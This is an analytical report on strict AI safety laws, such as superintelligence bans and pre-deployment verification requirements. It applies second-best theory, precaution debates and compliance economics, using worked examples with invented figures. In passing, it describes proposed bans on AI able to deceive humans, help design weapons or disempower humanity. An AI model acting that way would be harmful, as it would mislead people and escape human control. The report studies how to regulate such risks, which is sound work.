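# When strict AI safety rules raise or lower risk under imperfect verification

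## What strict AI safety rules require and what they assume

AI safety rules are laws, agreements and official procedures meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Many only require a developer to publish its precautions and report accidents. Strict rules ban a whole class of systems or keep a system out of use until someone has shown that it is safe. During 2026, legislators proposed strict rules in the United States Congress, the UK Parliament and at least one American city. Nobody can yet check whether anyone has broken the city's version.

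On 4 November 2026 the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7–0 to prohibit the distribution and deployment of artificial superintelligence within city limits. According to Askins (2026), in *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*, Dave Rollo, the council member who wrote the ordinance, uses the term for an autonomous system that outperforms people in virtually every cognitive field and improves its own technology without continuous human supervision. Rollo concedes that the city cannot currently enforce the ban. Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* attributes this to disagreement among experts about where the threshold lies and when a system will reach it.

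Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University who also works on cybersecurity, wants AI regulated but criticizes the ordinance. He compared it to a law against drugs that are "too strong" and asked how anyone would know. He is among those who think AI has already reached the level the ordinance bans, while Rollo, who wrote the ban, holds that no such system exists yet. RedState's *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the ordinance, describes practical obstacles as well. It argues that a police officer who saw the software open on an office computer could not tell whether it violated the ordinance, and that the council never explained how the city would test the software or get hold of it from a company in another state.

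The mayor, Kerry Thomson, vetoed the ordinance on 19 November. She asked how the city would identify violations and what authority it had over them, and she worried that enforcement might mean monitoring private digital activity (Indiana Public Media, *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance*, 2026). An override needs six votes on the nine-member council, which could first attempt one on 2 December. Rollo defends the ordinance by saying that enforcement was never its main purpose. He hopes that hundreds of cities will copy it and so force higher levels of government to act, and he thinks local bans could give individuals grounds to seek injunctions against AI companies. That purpose is coherent, but it means the ordinance would lower risk mainly through other governments' responses, and hardly at all through what it forbids in Bloomington.

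### Strict rules, checks and errors

In this report, a strict rule is either a blanket ban on a class of AI systems or a requirement that a system be fully verified as safe before its developer may deploy it. Bloomington's council has endorsed both. Its June 2026 resolution, City of Bloomington's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls for a moratorium on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with human-level ability across the board) until there is a "guarantee" that the technology aligns with human values and well-being. The November ordinance set similar conditions for ending its ban. RedState reports that, without a qualifying state law, the ban would lapse only after scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe to 99.9999 percent certainty and more than 95 percent of registered voters approved. However, Indiana Public Media reports that the council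 removed the 95 percent requirement by amendment. The scientific condition allows a one-in-a-million chance of error, and no current test of an AI system comes close to supporting that figure.

Verification means checking a fact on which a rule depends, which may be whether the developer complied or whether the system is safe enough. An inspector can often check compliance much as a tax auditor would, from records, site visits and interviews. Safety depends on how a system will behave in circumstances nobody has tried yet, so even full access to the developer's files does not settle it. A company can obey every clause of a rule and still release a dangerous model, or break the rule with a harmless one. Under a ban defined by what a system can do, however, officials must establish the system's capabilities before they can tell whether its developer complied, which is the kind of difficulty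 Bloomington faces.

Enforcement means detecting violations and imposing consequences for them. It requires verification, as well as jurisdiction, money and the will to act on the findings.

A check can approve a dangerous system or a violating developer (a false pass), or reject a safe system or a compliant developer (a false fail). Demanding more evidence of safety usually reduces false passes but increases false fails, unless the test also gets better at telling safe systems from dangerous ones.

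Whether a strict rule is worth having depends on total risk, the expected harm from all AI systems and all actors. That includes actors the rule does not reach, and it includes harms that withheld systems would have prevented. In symbols:

*R* = *H*(reached) + *H*(unreached) + *H*(withheld)

*H*(reached) is the expected harm from systems and developers under the rule, including its false passes and undetected violations. *H*(unreached) is the expected harm from everyone else, and *H*(withheld) is the harm that goes unprevented because a useful system arrives late or never. Suppose, with invented figures, that the terms are 80, 20 and 0 before a rule, for a total of 100. The rule cuts the first term to 50. If some development moves out of the rule's reach and raises the second term to 40, and delay adds 15 to the third, the total is 105. The rule has then raised overall risk, even though it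 reduced harm from the developers it covers. If the second term instead rises only to 25 and delay adds only 5, the total is 80. People who disagree about strict rules very often agree on the first term and dispute the other two.

### Rules in force and proposed at the end of 2026

The most far-reaching American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It contains both kinds of strict rule, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. After the pause, firms would submit plans to the department before development and get its final approval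 before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bills, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, are in committee.

Sanders and Casar have changed how they describe the AI systems their bill would ban. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The release issued when they introduced the bill, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The earlier wording therefore includes a system that only equals people at many tasks, while the later wording includes such a system only if it could also destroy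 or disempower humanity. The penalties are the same in both descriptions. Individuals face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors liken to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies face a "corporate death penalty".

British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September that would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to advocate an international ban. Andrea Miotti, whose non-profit ControlAI is behind the bill, argues for it in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, but does not describe a test for superintelligence or a penalty for building it.

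An older Senate bill, S. 2938 of September 2025, would require the Department of Energy to set up a programme within 90 days of enactment to test high-end systems for dangerous behaviour, and would fine developers that do not comply at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

State laws require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers (companies that train the most advanced models) to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for such reports, and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. In 2028 it will become the first state law to require annual independent audits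 of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Federal arrangements are only voluntary. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release (ExecutiveGov, *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

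| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What someone must check | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomington Ordinance 2026-29 | Passed 4 November, vetoed 19 November | Whether software in use in the city is superintelligence | City police and lawyers, at their discretion | Up to $2,500 a day |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: ban | In committee | Whether a system exceeds human cognition across most domains, could disempower humanity, or has a "precursor" trait | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |
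| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause and approval | In committee | Whether training passes 10^25 operations (as Landes reports); later, whether a system meets the department's rules | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | As for the ban |
| Sobel's UK bill | Introduced 8 September | Whether a system is superintelligence | Miotti names no body | Miotti names none |
| S. 2938 | Introduced September 2025 | Whether a system trained with more than 10^26 operations behaves dangerously | Department of Energy | At least $1 million a day |
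| State laws: California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | California in force; New York and Illinois from the start of 2027 | Whether a developer published a safety framework and reported incidents on time | State authorities; in Illinois also independent auditors, from 2028 | Up to $1 million per violation in California, and for a first violation in New York |
| Federal reviews before release | Order signed June 2026 | Whatever models developers choose to share | Federal agencies | None; voluntary |
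| White House Accord | Signed 29 September | Whether each company has a safety team and an outside auditor | Auditors whom the companies hire | None; voluntary |

None of the measures in force is a strict rule. They raise the compliance question, most of which an official can answer by looking for a document and a date. Nearly all the strict proposals depend on what a system can do or how it will behave. A bipartisan House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, lies somewhere between. The draft provides for "independent verification organizations", according to the official summary from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years, according to CQ Roll Call reporter Mollenkamp. If Congress passed it in that form, much of the state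 row in the table could no longer apply.

### Capability triggers and compute triggers

Every rule needs a trigger, the property that brings a system under it. A capability trigger is based on what the system can do. This applies the rule to the thing people fear, but there is no agreed test for the broadest capabilities.

Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the uncertainty extends beyond superintelligence itself, because the bill also covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's text, which lists six such traits and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one. One trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development.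 Roll Call also lists the capacity to deceive humans and the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Reason argues that this wording already outlaws the leading models, and the sponsors' September release gives that reading some support, since it said that today's AI can automate research to build smarter AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is a matter of opinion. The proposed department might set a numerical threshold by regulation, but it would then need a test that both developers and prosecutors accepted. A sponsor could fairly reply that the bill is meant to cover today's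 models, but then it is a much wider ban than its title suggests, and *H*(withheld) is correspondingly larger.

A compute trigger refers instead to the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model. Anyone with access to the records can estimate it:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity in use × seconds

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 percent of capacity, performs 4 × 10^18 operations a second. It would reach 10^25 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and 10^26 in about 290 days. A developer knows these quantities before training starts, so it can tell whether a rule will apply. Outsiders can compare the developer's figures with its chip purchases and electricity use.

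A count of training operations leaves out nearly everything else that makes a model dangerous, including its training data, the efficiency of the training method and the tools that users later connect to it. A modest model specialised in virology could pose a greater biological threat than a far larger one trained to translate contracts, but only the larger model would exceed the threshold. Better methods also let developers reach a given ability with less computing, so models below a threshold fixed in statute can become more capable over time. The two Senate bills set their thresholds a factor of ten apart, at 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which suggests that nobody has a firm basis for saying where danger begins.

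Legislators can combine compute thresholds with testing. S. 2938 uses compute to decide which developers must submit to testing, then uses the tests to assess danger. This is sensible because evaluators don't have to examine every model. But the tests still have to be good, and dangerous models below the compute threshold are not tested.

### Four assumptions

Strict rules promise a great deal under certain conditions, which their supporters do not always state. The most obvious condition is universal coverage, because a ban removes a danger only if it binds everyone able to create it. Miotti accepts this and argues that a national ban must come with an international one, since superintelligence built anywhere threatens every nation. Sanders and Casar would direct American policy towards agreements and export controls for the same reason. But their bill would bind American developers first,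 and Roll Call notes that some in the industry object to a mandatory pause at home on that ground.

A second assumption is that tests are accurate. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, dispute this. Common Dreams reports that, in response to legislative proposals from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, they argued that regulating models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. In their view, companies would then carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This is a serious objection to any rule that requires verified safety. It also applies to some bans, because if nobody can reliably measure a model's dangers, nobody can reliably say which models a capability ban covers. The argument best supports a halt triggered by something inspectors can count, but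 such a halt would also cover many harmless systems.

Checking must also be neither too expensive nor too intrusive. The precursor clause of the Sanders–Casar bill covers mere possession of a model as well as internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation before or without public release. Anyone can see evidence of a public release, but to find a model that a company runs only on its own servers, or a copy that someone keeps on a private machine, the state must inspect those computers. Thomson balked at such intrusion in one city, which had recently strengthened its protections against government surveillance.

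Finally, penalties have to be credible: a developer must expect to face them for violations and prefer to comply. Rollo himself said that fining OpenAI $2,500 a day, or $912,500 a year, would not matter. New York's maximum for a first violation, $1 million, is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company the law covers. Twenty years in prison would be a stronger deterrent, and the Sanders–Casar bill makes conviction easier by covering reckless violations as well as intentional ones. But prosecutors would still have to prove that the system had a forbidden trait, and where experts disagree about that, a developer may reasonably expect never to face the sentence.

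## Why the best rule in theory may not be the best rule in practice

When one of these assumptions fails, applying the strict rule wherever it still works does not necessarily bring us closer to the original goal. For example, if a law cannot bind every developer, binding only those within reach may not reduce risk. Economists proved this kind of result for markets in 1956, but the mathematics is general.

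Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the proof in "The General Theory of Second Best". *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) quotes Lancaster's later recollection of the example he used to illustrate it. An economy has three sectors: a competitive one, a monopoly that nobody can change, and a monopoly whose price a regulator controls. In a flawless economy, every price would equal marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. But with the unchangeable monopoly in place, the regulator should generally set a price above marginal cost, probably because a lower price would draw buyers away from the other monopoly's product, which they already buy too little of because of its high price.

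### The theorem of the second best

A first-best principle is the rule that would be best if everyone complied and every check were accurate and affordable. The second best is the best anyone can achieve when at least one condition of the first best fails. The theorem of the second best states that when one condition of an optimum can't be met, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable, even if still possible.

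The philosopher Robert Goodin compares this to buying a car. Someone who wants a new silver Rolls-Royce but cannot get one may prefer a year-old black Mercedes to a new silver Ford, even though the Ford matches the ideal in two of three respects. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, points out that the theorem is more surprising than such examples because it covers smooth problems, where a small departure from the ideal does little harm and getting as close as possible seems safe.

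His version of the derivation runs as follows. A planner chooses quantities *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ to make a value *F* as large as possible, within a limit *G*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = 0 on what is jointly possible. Write *F*ᵢ for the value that a little more of *x*ᵢ adds, and *G*ᵢ for how much of the limit it uses up. At the optimum, for every *i*,

*F*ᵢ − λ*G*ᵢ = 0

where λ is the price of the limit, in units of value. Dividing each equation by the last one removes λ:

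*F*ᵢ / *F*ₙ = *G*ᵢ / *G*ₙ

The rate at which the planner would willingly swap one good for another therefore equals the rate at which the world allows the swap. Now suppose that something holds goods 1 and *n* at the wrong ratio:

*F*₁ / *F*ₙ = *k* × *G*₁ / *G*ₙ, with *k* ≠ 1

The planner must respect this constraint too, and it has its own price, μ. The conditions become

*F*ᵢ − β*G*ᵢ − μ*H*ᵢ = 0

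where β takes the place of λ, and *H*ᵢ is the effect of a little more *x*ᵢ on the difference *F*₁/*F*ₙ − *k* × *G*₁/*G*ₙ. Dividing as before gives

*F*ᵢ / *F*ₙ = (*G*ᵢ / *G*ₙ) × [1 + μ*H*ᵢ/(β*G*ᵢ)] / [1 + μ*H*ₙ/(β*G*ₙ)]

The old condition for good *i* still holds only if the last fraction equals 1. As long as the constraint makes a difference, μ is not zero, so the fraction equals 1 only if *H*ᵢ/*G*ᵢ = *H*ₙ/*G*ₙ. This equality is not guaranteed. It does hold in "separable" problems, roughly those in which the amount of one good does not affect the trade-offs among the rest, but economists regard these as a special case.

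Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, quantifies the result. His model has three equally important goods, one of which carries a tax that nobody can remove. If that tax is 10 percent, the best tax on a second good is about 4.6 percent, rather than the zero that would be best without distortions. Abolishing a tax on the second good makes people worse off if the tax is anywhere up to 9.6 percent. If the fixed tax is 100 percent, the best tax on the second good rises to about 26 percent, and abolishing a tax of up to 61 percent makes people worse off.

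The theorem does not, however, show in which direction to deviate. Lipsey could calculate the right tax only because he had specified the whole economy. Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that policymakers who lack such knowledge should stick to first-best rules, because a deviation is as likely to go the wrong way as the right way, and mistakes do more harm the further policy strays from those rules. Lipsey replies that Ng's argument assumes the starting point is a perfect economy that has just acquired its first flaw. Real policymakers don't start there, and for them the same reasoning implies keeping the present policy, whatever it is. If Ng is also wrong about how quickly the harm grows, as Lipsey thinks, there is no general presumption in favour of any policy.

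Imperfect compliance sometimes calls for stricter AI rules, so the theorem is not a reason for lax ones. For example, a legislature that expects every developer to fall a tenth short of the required safety margin may do well to require a larger margin than it wants.

Economists disagree about whether the theorem has any practical use. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, first published in the *Cato Journal*, considers it suitable for blackboard demonstrations but not for public issues. Boadway (2017), in *Second-Best Theory*, reports that economists long ago built second-best reasoning into the cost–benefit analysis of public programmes. The critics are right that the theorem alone settles no policy question. But we don't need data to see that "this would be best if everyone complied" does not imply "this is best now", and arguments for strict AI rules often move from the first claim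 to the second without comment.

### A careful and a careless developer

The inference can fail for AI, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two developers each supply 50 units of AI use. The careful one causes 1 unit of harm per unit of use and the careless one causes 5, so total harm is 50 + 250 = 300. A legislature then requires verification before deployment. If both developers obeyed and halved their harm per unit of use, total harm would fall to 150.

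Suppose that only the careful developer obeys. Its harm per unit falls to 0.5, but verification makes its product slower or dearer, and *x* units of use move to the careless developer. Total harm is now

0.5 × (50 − *x*) + 5 × (50 + *x*) = 275 + 4.5*x*

If no use moves, the rule lowers risk by 25. Each unit that moves adds 4.5, so the rule raises risk overall once *x* exceeds 25 / 4.5, or about 5.6 units, which is 11 percent of the careful developer's business. How much use moves in such cases is an empirical question.

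The break-even point depends heavily on how much more harmful the careless developer is. If that developer caused harm of only 1.5 per unit, 25 units would have to move before the rule did net harm. If the two developers were equally harmful before the rule, all 50 would have to move to cancel the gain. Displacement is therefore a serious objection to a strict rule only when the developers outside its reach are much more dangerous than those inside.

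A ban on the careful developer ends any use that does not move elsewhere, so total harm is 5 × (50 + *x*), or 250 + 5*x*.

| Units that move | Total harm if the rule halves the careful developer's harm | Total harm if the rule bans the careful developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 | 250 |
| 2 | 284 | 260 |
| 5 | 297.5 | 275 |
| 8 | 311 | 290 |
| 10 | 320 | 300 |
| 20 | 365 | 350 |

The ban looks better for any given amount of movement, but the table leaves out *H*(withheld), the harm that the vanished use would have prevented. The ban will probably also move more use than the milder rule, since customers who lose a supplier altogether have more reason to look for another. If the milder rule moves 2 units and the ban moves 8, the milder rule has the lower total, 284 against 290, even without counting *H*(withheld).

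The link with the theorem is clearest if the legislature can choose any level of stringency. Let *s* be the share of its harm per unit that the careful developer must remove, and suppose that 20*s*² units move to the careless developer, so displacement grows faster as *s* rises. With full compliance and no displacement, total harm falls steadily as *s* rises, and the best choice is *s* = 1. If the rule cannot be enforced against the careless developer, total harm is lowest at about *s* = 0.28, at just under 293. Beyond *s* = 0.55 the rule is worse than none, and at *s* = 1 total harm reaches 350. The level that is best under full compliance can therefore be the worst one available without it. The optimum depends on the assumption about displacement, so these figures do not indicate the right level in practice.

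### Ideal and non-ideal theory

Political philosophers have argued about the same inference in other terms. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls distinguished ideal theory, which works out what justice requires if everyone complies and conditions are favourable, from non-ideal theory, which asks what to do when people act unjustly or conditions are bad. Valentini (2012), in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, recounts that Rawls devoted only a few pages to non-ideal theory because he believed that nobody could grasp its problems systematically without ideal theory. She separates the question of compliance from two others that are often confused with it: how far a theory should respect what is feasible, and whether it should describe a final goal or the next steps. A ban on superintelligence raises all three questions, because it assumes compliance, needs inspections that may not be feasible, and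 describes a final goal.

In *The Idea of Justice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2008) argues that we can choose well without knowing the ideal, just as we can compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is higher than both. We also can't rank imperfect arrangements by their distance from the ideal, because they fall short of it in different respects and we can't work out from the ideal how much weight each shortfall should get. For example, one AI law might bind every developer loosely, while another binds half of them tightly. Compared with strict rules for everyone, the first falls short in stringency and the second in coverage. To say which is closer, someone must first estimate the harm under each, and anyone who has those estimates can choose between the laws directly.

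In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory*, A. John Simmons (2010) defends Rawls and regards most of the critical attention to his distinction as superficial or misguided. In a passage that Valentini quotes, Simmons accepts Sen's point about mountains but argues that relative height settles the choice between two lesser peaks only if both lie on equally feasible paths to the highest, since a small improvement now may block a larger one later. Rollo defends the Bloomington ordinance in much this way, as a step towards laws elsewhere. The argument can equally count against a strict rule, because a national ban that fails in public could discredit the idea of an international one. Simmons is right that a legislature needs some view of its long-term goal, but he offers no way of telling which steps lead there, and people disagree about that in AI policy.

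Wiens argues that the theorem of the second best applies to ideals as well as policies, because bad circumstances also change the principles that state the right balance between values. If circumstances force the wrong balance between freedom and security, for example, the ideal balance between freedom and equality may no longer be right either. In Wiens's view, only the more basic standard by which we judge whole societies stays fixed. Most philosophers who use the theorem say instead that bad circumstances call for different institutions but leave the principles unchanged.

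His worked example does not really show this. In it, a society's score is *e* × *f* × *s* (equality, freedom and security), within the limit *f* + *e*²*s*² = 1. Equality and security appear only as the product *es*, so the model has only two quantities, and upsetting one balance automatically upsets the other. This does not affect the general argument, which rests on the derivation above.

Wiens's account of when the theorem does not apply is more useful for rule-makers. A ceiling on the amount of a single good adds a term to only one of the equations and does not change the balance among the other goods. A shortage of qualified inspectors may be such a limit. The regulator tests fewer systems than it would like, but it has no new reason to change the order in which it tests them. If only careful developers comply, however, the price of careful supply rises relative to careless supply, and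 the theorem applies when such a ratio is distorted.

### The distinction in AI ethics

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) applied Rawls's distinction to research on fair algorithms. Researchers in that field usually start with an ideal, such as equal outcomes for men and women, then define a metric for how far an algorithm falls short of it and adjust the algorithm to reduce the shortfall. Fazelpour and Lipton think this repeats the mistakes of ideal theory. They cite earlier work by Lipton and others on graduate admissions to a computer science programme. The algorithm was not allowed to consider gender but had to produce equal results for men and women. It did so by favouring applicants in subfields that women already chose, such as human–computer interaction. This put women at a disadvantage if they applied in subfields dominated by men, where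 the programme most needed them, so the algorithm may well have worsened the underlying problem while improving the metric.

Proofs also show that several attractive fairness metrics cannot all hold at once. Fazelpour and Lipton take this to mean that a single decision-maker in an unjust world cannot reach the ideal in every respect, and that closing one gap may widen another. They do not conclude that fairness is impossible. They also worry about companies that use a metric as a certificate. Pymetrics, a hiring platform, claimed based on one metric that its system was "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias". Westover and Sheffield fear that companies would use case-by-case approval of AI models in the same way.

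Estrada (2020), in *Ideal theory in AI ethics*, suggests that ethicists are drawn to the ideal approach partly because they come from many disciplines and can easily agree that fairness is a virtue, but not on what it requires in a particular case. He also points to funding, since technology companies pay for much of the research and abstract debate rarely threatens them. This is an insider's diagnosis, not a survey of the field. Non-ideal thinking can be stricter than people commonly assume, since someone who starts from actual harms and enforcement may well end up favouring a ban. Estrada himself complains that AI ethicists seldom argue for prohibition outside narrow uses, and he counts city bans on facial recognition among activists' few important victories.

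### Precaution and its critics

"Deploy nothing that has not been shown to be safe" is a first-best principle that many people find obvious. Environmental lawyers know it as a strong form of the precautionary principle. One version, by the law professor Richard Stewart, would prohibit any activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm unless its supporters can show that it poses "no appreciable risk".

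Cass Sunstein, also a law professor, accepts the weak forms of the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, states that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein calls such statements truisms, though useful ones, and suggests matching the response to the evidence, with more research when evidence of harm is weak, disclosure when it is stronger, and regulatory controls when it is stronger still. He objects to the strong forms because regulating and doing nothing both create risks, so a principle that forbids every risky course forbids every option.

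Suppose nobody has shown that a model for finding tumours in medical scans is safe. Under the strong principle, a hospital may not use it. But if the hospital's present methods miss tumours, nobody has shown that doing without the model is safe either. Sunstein suggests that people overlook the risk of doing without because they feel losses more keenly than missed gains and neglect the side effects of regulation. In terms of total risk, they consider *H*(reached) and forget *H*(withheld).

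A defender can answer that the principle applies only to deploying a system, not to withholding it. The principle then gives clear guidance, so Sunstein's charge of paralysis fails. But the defender has to explain why harm from deploying a system should count for more than harm from withholding it.

Irreversibility is one explanation. After a false fail, the developer can improve the system and try again, whereas after a false pass that ends in catastrophe there may be nobody left to learn from the mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a system is dangerous, *L* the loss from approving a dangerous system and *B* the loss from refusing a safe one. Approval makes sense only if *pL* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*B*, which means

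*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

If a mistaken approval is 99 times as bad as a mistaken refusal, the regulator should tolerate a 1 percent chance of danger. Bloomington's condition of 99.9999 percent certainty would be right if a mistaken approval were about a million times as bad. That ratio is reasonable for a system that might end civilisation but far too high for a chatbot that might give bad tax advice. Irreversibility therefore justifies very strict standards for a narrow class of systems, which the regulator still has to identify.

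Delay must also achieve something. Suppose that it costs *D*, that testing in the meantime catches a share *q* of dangerous systems, and that the rule reaches a share *r* of the danger. Delay is then worthwhile only if

*p* × *q* × *r* × *L* > *D*

With *p* at 1 percent, *L* at 10,000 and both testing and coverage perfect, the left side is 100. If testing catches only 30 percent and the rule covers half the danger, it falls to 15. A delay with a downside of 20 is therefore justified in the first case but not in the second. If *L* is 100,000, however, the left side is 150 even with imperfect testing and coverage, which easily justifies the delay. The best argument for strict rules under poor verification is that when the stakes are high enough, preventing even a small part of the danger is worth a great deal.

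But the formula assumes that the rule does not make anyone outside it more dangerous. Suppose harm in the two-developer example means the chance of a catastrophe. The rule still backfires once 5.6 units move, however severe the catastrophe, because its severity multiplies the risk from both developers equally. High stakes are a strong reason to accept the ordinary drawbacks of delay, but a legislature cannot use them to judge which of two policies makes the catastrophe less likely.

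Others distrust second-best reasoning because it can excuse any violation. Anyone who breaks a rule can ask the law to treat the violation as a given. Valentini gives an example in which justice requires the wealthy to give 60 percent of their income to the poor. A theorist who takes the selfishness of the wealthy for granted may recommend 1 percent, which hides how much they owe. The argument that a pause at home is pointless because foreigners will continue comes partly from the AI industry, which would lose money in a pause.

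An interested party can still be right about displacement, but its interest is a good reason to ask for evidence. In the example, the careful developer would have to show that more than 11 percent of its business would go to someone five times as harmful. Nobody should be able to base their case on a fact they control, as a company does when it cites its own intention to disobey. Even a well-founded claim of displacement may be a reason to pursue the careless developer rather than spare the careful one. Halving the careless developer's harm would reduce total harm by 125, five times as much as halving the careful developer's.

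A third group would reject the arithmetic. They hold that a developer has a duty not to expose people to serious danger, even if a competitor would do the same. Philosophers disagree about what we owe when others fail to do their part. In one of Valentini's cases, a rich woman should probably give the poor more than her fair share because nobody else gives anything. In another, a man may not have to join a protest that cannot succeed without others. Both cases concern results that need many contributors. But each developer can fulfil on its own a duty not to endanger people, and someone who poisons a well does wrong even if a neighbour was about to do it.

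The duty gives a developer a strong reason not to release a model it believes to be dangerous. Its demands are much less clear when a model is merely unproven, because every product carries some risk and the duty sets no threshold for acceptable risk. A legislature, unlike a developer, chooses for everyone and can foresee that some people will turn to a careless supplier. Sen argues that anyone with the power to reduce injustice has a strong reason to use it, and by that standard lawmakers are responsible for displacement they could have predicted. They may still punish reckless releases simply because recklessness is wrong, but that would not show that the punishment lowers total risk.

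## How stricter standards affect compliance

In the example of the careful and the careless developer, it was given which one would obey. In practice, each developer decides whether to obey, and the strictness of the rule affects that decision. Economists have studied this problem mainly in pollution control and workplace safety, where inspectors are scarce and fines are often small. In 1975, for example, American workplace safety inspectors made about one visit for every 50 firms and imposed an average fine of $26 per violation, so a firm that broke a rule could expect to pay about 52 cents.

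### A fixed penalty

The usual starting point is the economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, in which offenders treat a fine like any other cost of doing business. In the version that Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, gives for firms, a firm complies only if

cost of compliance ≤ probability of inspection × fine

The right side is the expected penalty. In 1979, W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser used this kind of model to ask how strict a standard should be if the agency cannot afford to make every firm comply. A tighter standard makes each complying firm safer, but fewer firms comply. According to Jones's *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited* (1989), they concluded that such an agency should usually set a looser standard than it would if it could make every firm comply.

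Suppose, with invented figures, that a standard of stringency *s* costs a firm *c* × *s*, that *c* varies evenly across firms from 1 to 3, and that the expected penalty is 6 for any violation. Firms that violate do nothing for safety. Everyone complies up to *s* = 2, because even the firm with the highest costs pays no more than 6. Beyond that point only firms with *c* ≤ 6/*s* comply, which is a share of (6 − *s*)/(2*s*). Average safety is *s* times that share:

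(6 − *s*) / 2

| Stringency *s* | Share of firms that comply | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 2 |
| 2.5 | 70% | 1.75 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 25% | 1 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0% | 0 |

The decline depends on how costs vary among firms. If *c* were spread evenly from 0 to 3, average safety would stay at 2 however strict the standard became. If *c* were 0.5 for half the firms and 3 for the other half, average safety would drop from 2 to about 1 as soon as *s* passed 2. It would then rise to 2 at *s* = 4 and 6 at *s* = 12, because the low-cost half would keep complying. A very strict standard can therefore produce high average safety when many firms can meet it at low cost. But the other firms would take no precautions, and if any one of them could cause a catastrophe, average safety would be a poor guide to total risk.

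Environmental policy offers a possible example. *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Policy* (Cohen, 1998) cites an estimate that banning the legal disposal of used oil and requiring people to reuse or recycle it would significantly increase illegal dumping. Dumping is more hazardous than the disposal the law had allowed, so the stricter rule could cause more pollution than the milder one.

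Strict AI rules resemble the fixed-penalty model more than most pollution rules do, because they usually don't allow partial compliance. A factory can exceed its emissions limit by a little or a lot, but a developer that completes nine-tenths of the required verification is still barred from deploying. If it has decided to deploy anyway, it gets no legal credit for that work.

### Penalties that grow with the violation

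Jones replied to Viscusi and Zeckhauser that their recommendation depends on the shape of the penalty. In the same example, suppose the expected penalty is 3 for each unit by which a firm falls short. At *s* = 2, a firm that does nothing still expects to pay 6, but at *s* = 4 it expects to pay 12. Each unit of safety costs a firm at most 3 and saves it 3 in penalties, so every firm complies and average safety equals *s*. If the agency can impose an expected penalty of only 2 per unit, the half of firms with *c* of 2 or less comply however strict the standard is, so average safety is *s*/2, which still rises as the standard tightens.

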